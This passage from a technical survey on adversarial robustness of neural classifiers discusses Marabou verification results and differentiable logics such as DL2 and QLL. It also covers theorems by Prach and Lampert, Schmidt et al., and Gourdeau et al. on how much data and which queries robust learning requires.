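| accuracy only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100 | 0 | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 |

The first row supports reading (c). The larger versions of the ordinarily trained networks labelled 88.2% of the clothing and 92.4% of the signs correctly, but classification robustness held for only three of the 200 clothing images and one of the 200 signs. Yet all randomly sampled points had satisfied standard robustness, and more than 98% had satisfied strong classification robustness, as one would expect if the failures fill only a tiny part of each ball.

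Casadio and colleagues do not count undecided images separately, so the remaining 98.5% and 99.5% could in principle include cases where Marabou ran out of time. One entry may omit an image, since 65.8% of 200 is not a whole number, but 131 out of 199 rounds to 65.8%.

But time limits probably don't explain the first row. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with small convolutional networks, gave Marabou 30 seconds per query and reported undecided cases separately. For five ordinarily trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, again with ε = 0.1, Marabou proved classification robustness for no image, left an average of 0.4% undecided and found counterexamples for the rest.

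The jump to 100% and 97% in the last row is harder to interpret because that network was trained against a bound at least ten times tighter. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz property limits the output change to Lε = 1, whereas the standard property allowed a change of 10. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps in proving a weaker one, but training for standard robustness with δ = 1, which they did not try, might have worked equally well.

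A network can also do better on the standard robustness test by shrinking its scores. Marabou cannot handle a softmax, so these networks output raw scores, limited to between −100 and 100. Dividing all the scores by ten makes every change in the output ten times smaller without changing any label. Some of the rise in standard robustness could therefore come from smaller scores rather than steadier labels. Classification robustness does not depend on the scale of the scores, and it rose much less, to 34% of the clothing images and 4.5% of the sign images.

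Raw scores also mean that strong classification robustness no longer implies classification robustness, because the correct label can score above 0.52 while a wrong label scores 5. This may be why training for the strong property added just one image to the classification column in each collection. The problem is clearer in the 2026 results. Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST for a raw-score version of the strong property. The networks satisfied it in the regions around 99% of the images Marabou checked, but labelled only 86.7% of the test set correctly. The property must therefore have held around many images that the networks mislabelled.

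The zeros for Lipschitz robustness may partly reflect the verifier's limits. Casadio and colleagues call this property "not yet feasible" for verifiers such as Marabou. But the property is also very demanding close to x̂, where a ReLU network is usually a weighted sum of the pixels. There, the absolute weights of each output must add up to at most 10 over all 784 pixels, or about 0.013 per pixel on average. One gradient calculation can check this condition, so many failures should be easy to confirm without a verifier. In the attack tests, only the clothing network trained for the Lipschitz property showed any resistance to attacks on that property. For that network, it is unclear whether the zero means that counterexamples exist everywhere or that Marabou could not find proofs.

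Two training methods are missing from the table because Casadio and colleagues tested them only with attacks. Adversarial training gave the best defence against attacks on standard and strong classification robustness, followed by training for the Lipschitz property. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy the most, from 88.2% to 85.1% on clothing and from 92.4% to 83.5% on signs. Training for the Lipschitz property gave accuracies of 86.6% on clothing and 93.1% on signs. Data augmentation slightly improved accuracy but left the small networks easier to attack than ordinary training did. It made an 18-layer network harder to attack, though less so than the other methods.

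### Better losses and misleading attacks

Using their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits for standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. The share of adversarial samples that satisfied the property rose from 0.49% to 92.38%, while accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. They did not verify these networks, and they acknowledge that loss-based methods give almost no formal guarantees.

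The 2026 experiments show how much such attack results can differ from what can be proved. In 2022, Casadio and colleagues thought classification robustness could not be expressed in DL2, because picking the highest score is not differentiable. Flinkow and colleagues expressed it as comparisons between the correct label's score and each label's score, joined by "and". They trained digit classifiers for it with several logics, including a new one called quantitative linear logic (QLL). Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic that predates machine learning, translates "and" into the minimum of two truth values. The table gives averages over five runs with ε = 0.2, in per cent.

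| Training | Accuracy | Random points that pass | Images that withstand an attack using the training logic | Images that withstand an attack using QLL | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy only | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel logic | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

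An attack with a different loss from the one used in training breaks nearly all the Gödel networks, and Marabou found counterexamples for 99.6% of the images it checked. The networks appear very robust when the attack uses the same logic as the training, so anyone who had tested them only with that loss would have concluded that the training had worked.

Flinkow and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from losses that go flat as soon as the property holds. On network B, the DL2 penalty is zero, and so has no slope, wherever the output is within 0.2 of B(0). An attack can therefore make progress only if it starts in the 22.6% of the ball where the property fails. Without the max(0, …), the loss still has a slope below the limit, and an attack reaches the pulse from 40% of starting points. Training would also keep lowering the factor c past 5, to about 1.7, where the pulse is no longer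 the highest point in the ball.

QLL does without this cut-off. It translates "a ≤ b" into a − b, which becomes negative when the comparison holds with room to spare, and it joins two losses u and v with a smooth version of the maximum:

"u and v" = (1/p) · log(e^(pu) + e^(pv)).

Suppose the correct label scores 2.0 and two wrong labels score 2.3 and 1.0. Subtracting the correct score from each wrong score gives u = 0.3 and v = −1.0. With p = 5, the value used in the table, the combined loss is 0.3003. The failing comparison gets almost all of the gradient, and the other gets about 0.15%. If the correct score rises to 2.4, the DL2 penalty is 0 and provides no further gradient, but the QLL loss is about −0.1 and training continues to widen the lead.

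The results are still uneven. The standard deviation of the proved share was 23.2 percentage points for QLL and 21.6 for DL2. DL2's mean was 10.4%, so one of its five runs must have reached nearly 50% and the other four almost nothing. On Fashion-MNIST, QLL training reached 23.2% at the same radius. Flinkow and colleagues say that they cannot fully separate the effects of the unbounded scale and the smooth "and", and that they have no bound connecting a low loss to a verified property.

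A weaker requirement, tested in another experiment, was much easier to meet. It was only that no change within ε = 0.1 should make the network rank a shoe above the correct item of clothing, or an item of clothing above the correct shoe. Ordinary training achieved this for 19% of the Fashion-MNIST images, and the best QLL setting achieved it for 97.4%. How badly ordinary training does therefore depends a good deal on which property the verifier checks.

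Writing the property once and using it for both training and verification removes one source of error. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, expresses classification robustness as a short program with an explicit "forall" over changes to the image. For each handwritten digit, the software turns this program into nine queries for Marabou. Vehicle's designers also want to generate the training loss from the same program, but that is safe only if the logic behind the translation is sound.

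In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (February 2026), Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues formalised six differentiable logics in about 9,400 lines of Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Among other properties, they examined whether improving one part of an "and" always improves the whole, which training needs to make progress on every part. Gödel logic lacks this property because it uses the minimum, so only the smaller value counts. They also proved rules of inference for DL2 sound, corrected mistakes in earlier handwritten proofs, and wrote standard robustness as a single formal statement from which each logic yields its own loss. They left open how these losses relate to ordinary true-or-false logic when formulas include comparisons between numbers.

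DL2 does have such a theorem. Its loss is 0 exactly when the property holds. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that the loss in real training is never exactly 0, and that the theorem does not explain why a smaller loss should mean a better network. They prove that in QLL every value of the loss has a logical meaning, as a degree to which the specification holds. This result covers only specifications without "for all", so for robustness it applies to the condition at a single x, not to the search through the ball.

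### Whether this still counts as learning from data

For standard and Lipschitz robustness, the penalty added to the loss compares the network's output at x with its output at x̂, without using the labels. Casadio and colleagues recommend this because a penalty based on the correct label would also raise the loss of a network that is robust around an image but misclassifies it.

The methods add a requirement that Flinkow and colleagues call "extraneous" to fitting the data. If an engineer chose a radius so large that a 7 could turn into a 1 within it, the training program would still optimize the network for robustness over that radius.

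Still, ordinary training also relies on more than data. People choose the architecture, the loss and the step size, and these choices reflect assumptions about the task, as Min and Vidal's activation function for clustered data did. Data augmentation is especially hard to classify because a program generates the altered copies from a rule that an engineer wrote, but everyone would call the same labelled examples data if people had photographed and labelled them.

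The word "alone" in Cordeiro and colleagues' claim probably excludes all three methods. If so, the experiments support the claim for ordinary training. They also show that adding a one-line rule can make a large difference without any new photographs. Neither Casadio and colleagues nor the later experiments varied the number of training images, so the results don't show whether ordinary training fails because it has too few examples or because its objective ignores the rest of the ball.

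## A problem where accuracy is easy to learn and robustness is not

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, studied how much the number of training examples matters, and they began with a theorem. For any data set size n, they construct a family of problems with two labels such that:

1. every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy;
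2. a single linear rule has 100% ordinary accuracy on all of them;
3. every learning algorithm that receives n examples has, on average over the family, a robust accuracy below 51%.

A classifier that always gives the same answer would average 50% robust accuracy (one minus the robust error) on this family. Prach and Lampert call the result "No Free Robustness", and its proof resembles that of the older no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learner beats guessing on unseen inputs when all labellings are equally likely.

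### Large coordinates and a tiny one

An input has k coordinates. The first k − 1 are each +1 or −1, chosen by fair coin flips, so they form a random corner of a (k − 1)-dimensional cube. A function φ, unknown to the learner, labels each corner +1 or −1. The last coordinate is s·φ(x₁, …, x_{k−1}), where s is a tiny positive number, so its sign is the label.

For example, suppose k = 3, s = 0.001, and φ is +1 when the two large coordinates agree and −1 when they differ. Then (1, 1, 0.001) and (−1, −1, 0.001) have the label +1, while (1, −1, −0.001) and (−1, 1, −0.001) have the label −1. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four corners, and each is a separate problem in the family.

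Anyone who knows φ can classify robustly by replacing each large coordinate with its sign and then looking up φ. A change of length less than 1 cannot turn a +1 into a negative number, so taking signs undoes the change.

The linear rule outputs the sign of the last coordinate. It is correct on every input of every problem in the family and needs no training. But an attacker who is allowed to change the input by s can set the last coordinate to 0, where it carries no information about the label.

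After that change, the learner needs the value of φ at the corner in question. Suppose the training data for k = 3 cover two of the four corners. Four of the sixteen functions agree with the labels at those two corners. At each of the other two corners, two of these four functions give +1 and two give −1, so any answer is wrong for half of them.

### Working it out for 1,000 examples

Prach and Lampert set k = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For n = 1,000 the logarithm is 9.97, so k = 10 + 7 = 17. The cube has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 corners, and 1,000 examples reach at most 1.5% of them. Even if the learner makes no mistakes on those, it is wrong half the time on the rest, so its average robust error is at least

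½ · (1 − 1000/2¹⁶) = ½ − 1000/2¹⁷ ≈ 49.2%.

The bound applies to every learner, including one that knows ε, the distance and the whole construction apart from φ. Neither adversarial training nor adding copies of the examples with a last coordinate of 0 helps. The bound is the most direct support so far for reading (b), that no learner can get robustness from examples alone.

The proof does not support the reason that Cordeiro and colleagues gave, though, which was that infinitely many inputs lie outside the data set. It uses only one point in each ball, and the learner can know in advance which one. The learner lacks the labels of corners it has not seen. A classifier can use the tiny last coordinate to be accurate without those labels, but a robust classifier cannot use it. Deleting that coordinate from the data would produce an ordinary accuracy problem in which the learner lacks the same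 information.

Prach and Lampert fix the number of examples, n, and then choose a family of problems too large for it. But any one of these problems can be learned robustly with enough data. On the 17-coordinate problems, a learner that memorises the label of every corner it has seen and guesses elsewhere has an expected robust error of about ½·e^(−n/65,536), which falls to 1% at about 256,000 examples. Each additional coordinate doubles that number, so 41 coordinates require about 4.3 trillion. This is consistent with *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026), where the sufficient number of examples grows with the VC dimension, because the robust classifiers for all possible φ have a VC dimension of 65,536 when k = 17.

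Finally, the 51% is an average over all 2^65,536 functions φ, nearly all of which have no pattern. If φ is just the first coordinate, a learner that ignores the tiny coordinate and tries simple rules first will find φ from about a dozen examples. The theorem gives no bound for problems like this, where the large features follow a rule that the learner tries early. Photographs may well be such a problem, since people learn to recognise objects in them and are not fooled by tiny changes.

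### How much data is always enough

Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound. Suppose that all inputs lie in the unit cube, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, and that some classifier is correct on everything within distance r of every input, in the maximum norm. Then

n ≥ 37 · ⌈1/r⌉^k

examples are enough for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its average robust accuracy is at least 99%, although only at radius r/2. With r = 0.1, the bound is 37,000 examples for k = 3 and 370 billion for k = 10.

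The proof starts from the fact that two inputs with different labels must be at least 2r apart, because otherwise a point between them would need both labels. Suppose a fresh input is less than r from a training example, which must then have the same label. If an attacker moves the input by r/2, it is less than 1.5r from that example and at least 1.5r from every training example with another label. The nearest neighbour therefore still gives the right answer.

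To show that such a neighbour is likely, Prach and Lampert cut the cube into ⌈1/r⌉^k boxes with sides of at most r. A new input can lack such a neighbour only if it lands in a box without a training example. For a box of probability p, the probability that the input lands there and the box has no training example is p(1 − p)^n, which is at most 1/(en) for any p. The sum over all boxes is at most ⌈1/r⌉^k/(en), which equals 1/(37e), just under 1%, when n = 37·⌈1/r⌉^k.

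The two bounds match only in that both grow exponentially with k. If we rescale the 17-coordinate problems to the unit cube, r can be anything below ½, and the upper bound is 37·3¹⁷, or about 4.8 billion examples, compared with the roughly 256,000 that memorising the corners took.

Real images seem to meet the assumption that a robust classifier exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured distances between images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes r = 0.1 realistic for these images, though a larger collection could contain closer pairs.

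With k = 3,072, the bound is 37·10^3,072 images. But photographs occupy only part of the cube. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 behaves like data with about 28 dimensions, based on how quickly nearest neighbours get closer as the data set grows. Even so, they calculate that bringing typical neighbours to within a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

### A milder gap between two clouds of points

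Six years earlier, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved a smaller gap for a less contrived problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, so the two classes form round clouds centred on θ and −θ. The learner does not know θ, which has length √k, and σ can be as large as a constant times k^(1/4).

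A single example (x, y) is enough to get an error of at most 1%, with high probability. The learner uses yx as the weights and answers with the sign of the weighted sum. For robustness at radius ε ≤ ¼ in the maximum norm, a number of examples proportional to ε²√k is enough. With fewer than about ε²√k/log k examples, every learner has an expected robust error of nearly one half.

A numerical case shows where the gap comes from. Let k = 10,000, let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ = 5. Each coordinate of one example is mostly noise, but the weak signals add up over 10,000 coordinates. On fresh positive inputs, the weighted sum averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost never negative.

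Now an attacker changes every coordinate by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the sum. The sum falls by 0.25 times the total of the absolute weights. That total is about 40,700, mostly because of noise, so the sum falls by about 10,200 and the classifier is wrong about half the time. If the learner averages four examples instead, the noise in the weights halves, the attacker can lower the sum by only about 5,400, and the robust error is well below 1%.

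So in this case robustness requires four examples instead of one. In general, for a fixed ε, the number of examples needed doubles when k quadruples, whereas in the hypercube family it doubles with every added coordinate. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues also needs only one fixed change per class, so the difficulty again does not come from the ball containing infinitely many points.

They also found a problem where the gap can disappear. Each coordinate is +1 or −1 and is slightly more likely than not to match the pattern of its class. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But if the learner first replaces each coordinate with its sign, one example is enough for a robust error of at most 1% at any ε below 1. Schmidt and colleagues built a similar step into networks for the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits, and the networks then needed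 far fewer examples to become robust. On CIFAR-10 the step made no significant difference. In the hypercube family, taking signs undoes the attack just as well, but it gives the learner no information about φ.

The learner needs few labels in the Gaussian problem. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) both show that a classifier trained on a few labelled examples can label the rest well enough for robust learning. In the hypercube family, every unlabelled input already contains its label in the last coordinate, but the learner still has to see most of the corners.

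### Networks that certify their own answers

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose robustness takes little computation to prove, to find out whether photographs behave like the hypercube. Such a network satisfies Lipschitz robustness with L = 1 everywhere, not just within a ball, so its list of scores never moves farther in Euclidean distance than its input does.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used the link between Lipschitz constants and score gaps to certify balls. Suppose that the highest score leads the runner-up by m. An attacker who moves the input by a distance t can move the list of scores by at most t. The most damaging way to use this is to lower the top score by t/√2 and raise the runner-up by t/√2, which narrows the gap by √2·t. The label therefore cannot change as long as

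t < m/√2.

If the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the network is robust around that input up to a radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

This takes one run of the network, whereas complete verification of an ordinary ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong answer also gets a large radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the network labels correctly and certifies at radius ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a ball can be free of counterexamples even when the gap is too small to prove it.

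The simplest way to make a network 1-Lipschitz is to make each layer 1-Lipschitz, since the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of their constants. ReLU already has a constant of 1. A layer of weighted sums stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector, so dividing the weights by that factor is enough.

Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the product of the layers' constants is usually much larger. For example, suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks therefore prefer layers that preserve all lengths exactly or nearly, because the product is then close to the true constant.

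### More photographs, more certified accuracy

Prach and Lampert trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and certified their accuracy at a Euclidean radius of ε = 36/255, about 0.14. To certify an image at that radius, the correct label's score must lead by about 0.2. Smaller subsets got proportionally more passes, so every run used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy, and the convolutional network reached 62% with all the images. Training longer on the same images helped much less.

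At 5 points per doubling, reaching 95% would require about a hundred times as many photographs. The real number is probably higher, because the curve must flatten near 100%, as it did on MNIST. Images from a generative model continued the trend, though with diminishing gains for these 1-Lipschitz networks.

The networks were flexible enough to become robust on their training images, but much of that robustness did not extend to new ones. Without data augmentation, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius. It did much worse on the test images at every radius. Schmidt and colleagues had seen the same pattern with adversarial training. Their network fully fitted the CIFAR-10 training set under attack, but classified only 47% of the test images correctly under attack.

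The special architecture does not explain the failure either. By changing one setting in the loss, Prach and Lampert trained the same 1-Lipschitz design to 93.2% accuracy with no certified accuracy, or to 76.8% accuracy with 61.7% certified. In his thesis, *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (2025), Prach also tried an activation function that lets these networks represent more functions. At this radius, it changed certified accuracy by less than one point in each of nine comparisons.

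Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance, but later work makes that look too strong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reached 73.2% certified accuracy at the same radius without additional images. Their better design and larger network gained 11 points, about as much as two doublings of the data did in the earlier experiment. But when they enlarged the network further, certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to the small data set.

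### Does CIFAR-10 have a tiny coordinate?

The hypercube problem is hard because a tiny feature predicts the label, and the large features don't help without φ. Prach and Lampert looked for something similar in photographs using principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the space of all images, sorted by how much the images vary along them. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 of these components. The researchers kept only some components of each image and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what remained. The table gives percentages, with certified accuracy at ε = 36/255.

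| Components kept | Share of variance | Accuracy, test | Certified, training | Certified, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 2049–3072 | 0.02 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| all | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Components 513 to 3,072 correspond to the tiny coordinate. They hold just 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these components labelled 85% of the test images correctly. The 1-Lipschitz network could not use them, and its certified accuracy was 9%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

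The first 16 components resemble the large coordinates. A network can fit the training images with them, but it generalises poorly. Adding the small components to these 16 doubled ordinary accuracy, from 43% to 86%, but raised certified accuracy only from 31% to 35%.

That combination is the closest match to the hypercube, and Prach and Lampert had to delete components 17 to 512 to get it. When they kept those components and left out the small ones, certified accuracy was 61%, almost the same as for complete images. So CIFAR-10 also contains features that are large enough to survive an attack and regular enough to learn from 50,000 examples, which the hypercube family lacks. Even the first 16 components gave 31% certified accuracy on new images, about three times the rate from guessing, whereas no learner does noticeably better than guessing in the hypercube family. Prach and Lampert describe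 the effect on real data as "less drastic" than in the theorem.

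## Two rules that no amount of data can tell apart

Each of Prach and Lampert's problems becomes learnable with enough examples. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* that no number of examples is enough for another problem, even though the learner only has to choose between two simple rules. This result depends on which answers count as correct inside a ball.

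### Two meanings of a correct ball

Let c be the true rule, which gives every possible input its correct label, and let h be the classifier that the learner produces. Robust error counts a fresh input x as a failure if h gets any point z in its ball wrong. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two meanings of "wrong":

- constant-in-the-ball: h(z) ≠ c(x), so every point should get the correct label of the centre;
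- exact-in-the-ball: h(z) ≠ c(z), so every point should get its own correct label.

The two meanings coincide if the true label never changes inside a ball, which people usually assume for tiny changes to photographs. Prach and Lampert used the constant version, as most researchers do. It is more practical because the data contain the label of x and a program can compute h(z). The exact version needs the true label of z, which is normally not in the data.

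### One string out of 56

Let every input be a string of k = 10 bits. An adversary may flip up to two of them, so ε = 2, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. The learner knows that one of these rules is true:

- rule 1: the label is yes if bits 1 and 2 are on, and otherwise no;
- rule 2: the label is yes if bits 1, 2 and 3 are on, and otherwise no.

The distribution D always produces the all-zero string, which both rules label "no". The training data are therefore n copies of one example, and every new input is the same string.

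The ball around the all-zero string contains the 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 strings with at most two bits on. Under rule 2, all 56 have the label no. Under rule 1, 1100000000 has the label yes and the other 55 have the label no. Suppose a classifier gets those 55 right. Its exact-in-the-ball robust error then depends on its answer to the remaining string:

| Answer to 1100000000 | Robust error if rule 1 is true | Robust error if rule 2 is true |
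|---|---|---|
| yes | 0 | 1 |
| no | 1 | 0 |

Mistakes on the other strings can only increase these numbers. If a coin flip decides which rule is true, every classifier has an expected robust error of at least ½. More examples don't help, because they are all the same. Unlimited computation doesn't help either, nor does knowing ε, D and both rules.

Ordinary learning is trivial here, since a classifier that always answers no has zero error under either rule. The two rules together have a VC dimension of 1, the lowest possible for a class with more than one member, whereas Prach and Lampert needed an enormous class. The ball is also finite, and a single string in it is enough to make robust learning fail. So under the exact-in-the-ball meaning of robustness, reading (b), that no learner can get robustness from examples alone, is true here in its strictest form.

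### Always answering no

The same problem is trivial under the constant-in-the-ball meaning. "Always no" has a robust error of zero whichever rule is true, so a learner can choose it without looking at any data. But if rule 1 is true, "always no" gives the wrong answer on 1100000000. Rule 1 itself has a robust error of 1 by this measure, because two flips change its label.

The true rule can have a high error under ordinary distributions too. Suppose all strings are equally likely, the adversary may flip one bit, and rule 1 is true. One flip can change rule 1's label unless bits 1 and 2 are both off, so its constant-in-the-ball error is ¾. "Always no" is wrong only where both bits are on, so its error is ¼. Gourdeau (2023) proves in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that "always no" has a lower error than the true rule in this setting for every monotone conjunction,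 a rule that requires all the bits on some list to be on.

Like every constant function, "always no" also satisfies the formula of Cordeiro and colleagues. The two-rule theorem therefore doesn't show that networks cannot learn the property in that formula, because it concerns the more demanding property of being right throughout the ball. Gourdeau considers the constant version suitable where the classes are well separated, and the exact version more relevant where many inputs lie close to a boundary.

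### Is the distribution to blame?

D is unrealistic, since nobody collects a data set of identical examples. Gourdeau calls the distribution behind the general impossibility theorem "quite unnatural" and also objects that if two features are always equal in the data, an input in which they differ may not represent anything real, and it may be unfair to expect a learner to label it correctly. The same objection could apply to 1100000000, since D never produces a string with any bit on.

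A distribution that gives every string a positive probability avoids part of this objection. Suppose bits 1, 2 and 3 are each on with probability 0.001, independently, and the other bits are fair coin flips. The two rules differ only on strings that start with 110, which have a probability of about one in a million. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 99.9% chance of containing none of them, yet 99.9% of strings drawn from this distribution are within two flips of one. Every learner therefore has an expected robust error of at least 49.9%.

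Five million examples would almost certainly include such a string and show which rule is true. But learnability requires a single n that is enough for every D, and for any n we can replace 0.001 with something smaller. Gourdeau and colleagues used an argument of this kind in 2019 to prove that only trivial classes are learnable for every distribution, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. A trivial class contains at most two rules, and if it contains two, they disagree on every input, so one example identifies the true one.

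Monotone conjunctions are hard to learn robustly even when all strings are equally likely, so for them the difficulty does not come only from odd distributions. Let ε = 10, and take two monotone conjunctions, each with its own list of 20 bits. A random string satisfies a given conjunction with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so 1,024 examples will almost certainly all be labelled no under both rules. But at least half of all strings have ten or more of the bits on a given list switched on, and the adversary can switch on the rest. The two rules therefore disagree somewhere in the ball around at least about half of all strings. A learner that cannot tell which rule is true has an expected robust error of at least 25%.

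Gourdeau shows that the number of examples must grow at least as fast as 2^(κε) for any κ below 2, once ε is large enough, so each additional flip nearly quadruples this lower bound. Without an adversary, the number of examples needed to learn conjunctions grows only in proportion to k.

The problem disappears when the adversary may flip only a few bits. With two flips instead of ten, the adversary can satisfy a given 20-bit rule from only 0.02% of strings, so "always no" is nearly perfect. For short rules, the learner can find the exact list. It starts with all k bits on the list and removes every bit that is off in any example labeled yes. For a three-bit rule among 100 bits, 148 random examples are enough to do this with 99% probability.

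Gourdeau and colleagues combined the two cases to prove that a number of examples polynomial in k is enough if ε grows no faster than log k. If ε grows faster, no polynomial number is enough, even under the uniform distribution. The positive result also holds for other distributions, as long as flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a fixed factor. This condition allows features to be correlated, but not to be exact copies of one another.

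A parity rule labels a string by whether an odd number of listed bits are on, so flipping one listed bit always changes the label. But two different parity rules disagree on half of all strings, so a learner can soon identify the true one from ordinary examples. The learner then makes no errors, however many bits the adversary flips. Long conjunctions are harder because two of them can agree on nearly all random strings and still disagree on strings a few flips away.

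In 2023 Gourdeau left open whether linear classifiers on bit strings, which include conjunctions, also tolerate log k flips. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm with a different goal for linear classifiers on real inputs, under an assumption about the distribution. The algorithm keeps both the ordinary error and the share of inputs close to a label change small, and the constant-in-the-ball error is at most the sum of the two.

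### Asking for labels near the data

In the two-rule example, a learner could ask someone for the label of 1100000000. This is a local membership query, in which the learner picks a point near a training example and receives its true label. One query is enough because there are only two candidate rules and the learner knows where they differ.

These queries help much less when the candidates include all conjunctions, even those that require some bits to be off. Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2022 that under the uniform distribution, a learner with 2^ε examples and 2^(ε−1) queries can still have an expected robust error of 15/256, about 6%, regardless of how it chooses its queries or how far from the data they may be.

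Their proof counts the candidates that remain. On a list of 2ε bits, there are 2^(2ε) conjunctions that use every bit, one for each pattern of on and off. A string labeled "no" rules out only the pattern it matches. For ε = 10, there are about a million patterns, and 1,024 examples and 512 queries together rule out at most 1,536 of them.

The proof doesn't work for monotone conjunctions, where each list allows only one pattern. If the learner may query any string, it can identify a monotone conjunction with k queries. Each query is the all-ones string, whose own label must be yes, with a different bit turned off. But these strings may look nothing like the data. Gourdeau cites a 1992 experiment with handwritten characters in which a learner's queries often looked meaningless to the people labelling them. For this reason, later researchers restricted queries to the neighbourhood of the data.

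*Contrastive* examples give the learner more information than labels alone. In *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, each labelled example comes with another example of the opposite label, ideally the nearest one. For the all-zero string, the nearest would be 1100000000 under rule 1 and 1110000000 under rule 2, so a single pair would be enough to distinguish the rules.

### An oracle that compares the whole ball

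Gourdeau and colleagues introduced a stronger query, the local equivalence query. The learner submits its current classifier and a training example to an oracle that has access to the true rule. The oracle either confirms that the classifier matches the rule throughout the ball around that example or returns a point in the ball where they differ.

For conjunctions, the learner starts with all 2k = 20 possible conditions, which require each bit to be both on and off. No string can meet them all, so the first classifier outputs no for every string. The learner submits this classifier with the all-zero string and ε = 2.

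If rule 2 is true, the oracle confirms the classifier at once. If rule 1 is true, the oracle must return 1100000000, the only string in the ball where the classifier is wrong. The learner then deletes the ten conditions that this string violates. The remaining conditions require bits 1 and 2 to be on and bits 3 to 10 to be off, so the new classifier outputs yes only for 1100000000. The oracle confirms it, and the robust error is zero after one example and two queries. The learner has not found the full rule in either case, because its classifier is still wrong about 1110000000. The adversary cannot use that string because it is three flips away from the all-zero string.

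The method works for conjunctions under every distribution. Each query either confirms a training example or removes at least one condition, and removing conditions never invalidates an example that the oracle has already confirmed. The learner therefore needs at most n + 2k queries. For k = 10, 1,560 examples and 1,580 queries are enough for a robust error of at most 1% with 99% probability, regardless of ε.

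However, the oracle must check a ball at least as large as the adversary's. If it checks only one flip in the two-rule example, it confirms "always no" under both rules, and the expected robust error is still at least ½. Gourdeau and colleagues prove the same for every ε, using one rule that requires the first ε bits to be on and another that requires the first ε + 1. An oracle that checks up to ε − 1 flips cannot distinguish them. Checking a larger ball than necessary can also hurt, because the oracle may return distant counterexamples that reveal less. Gourdeau gives a problem with an adversary limited to one flip in which one query to a one-flip oracle is enough, but a learner may need log₂ k queries to an oracle that compares all strings.

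With real-valued inputs, the exchange may never end. Suppose the true label is yes above some unknown threshold between 0 and 1. However close the learner's threshold is to the true one, the oracle can return a point between them. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore limit the adversary's precision, so that a counterexample counts only if the classifier is also wrong everywhere within a small distance of it. If that distance is 1/1,024, a learner that always guesses the midpoint of the remaining interval makes at most nine mistakes. They use the same limit to keep the number of queries finite for linear classifiers with many inputs.

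### A verifier and a person in place of the oracle

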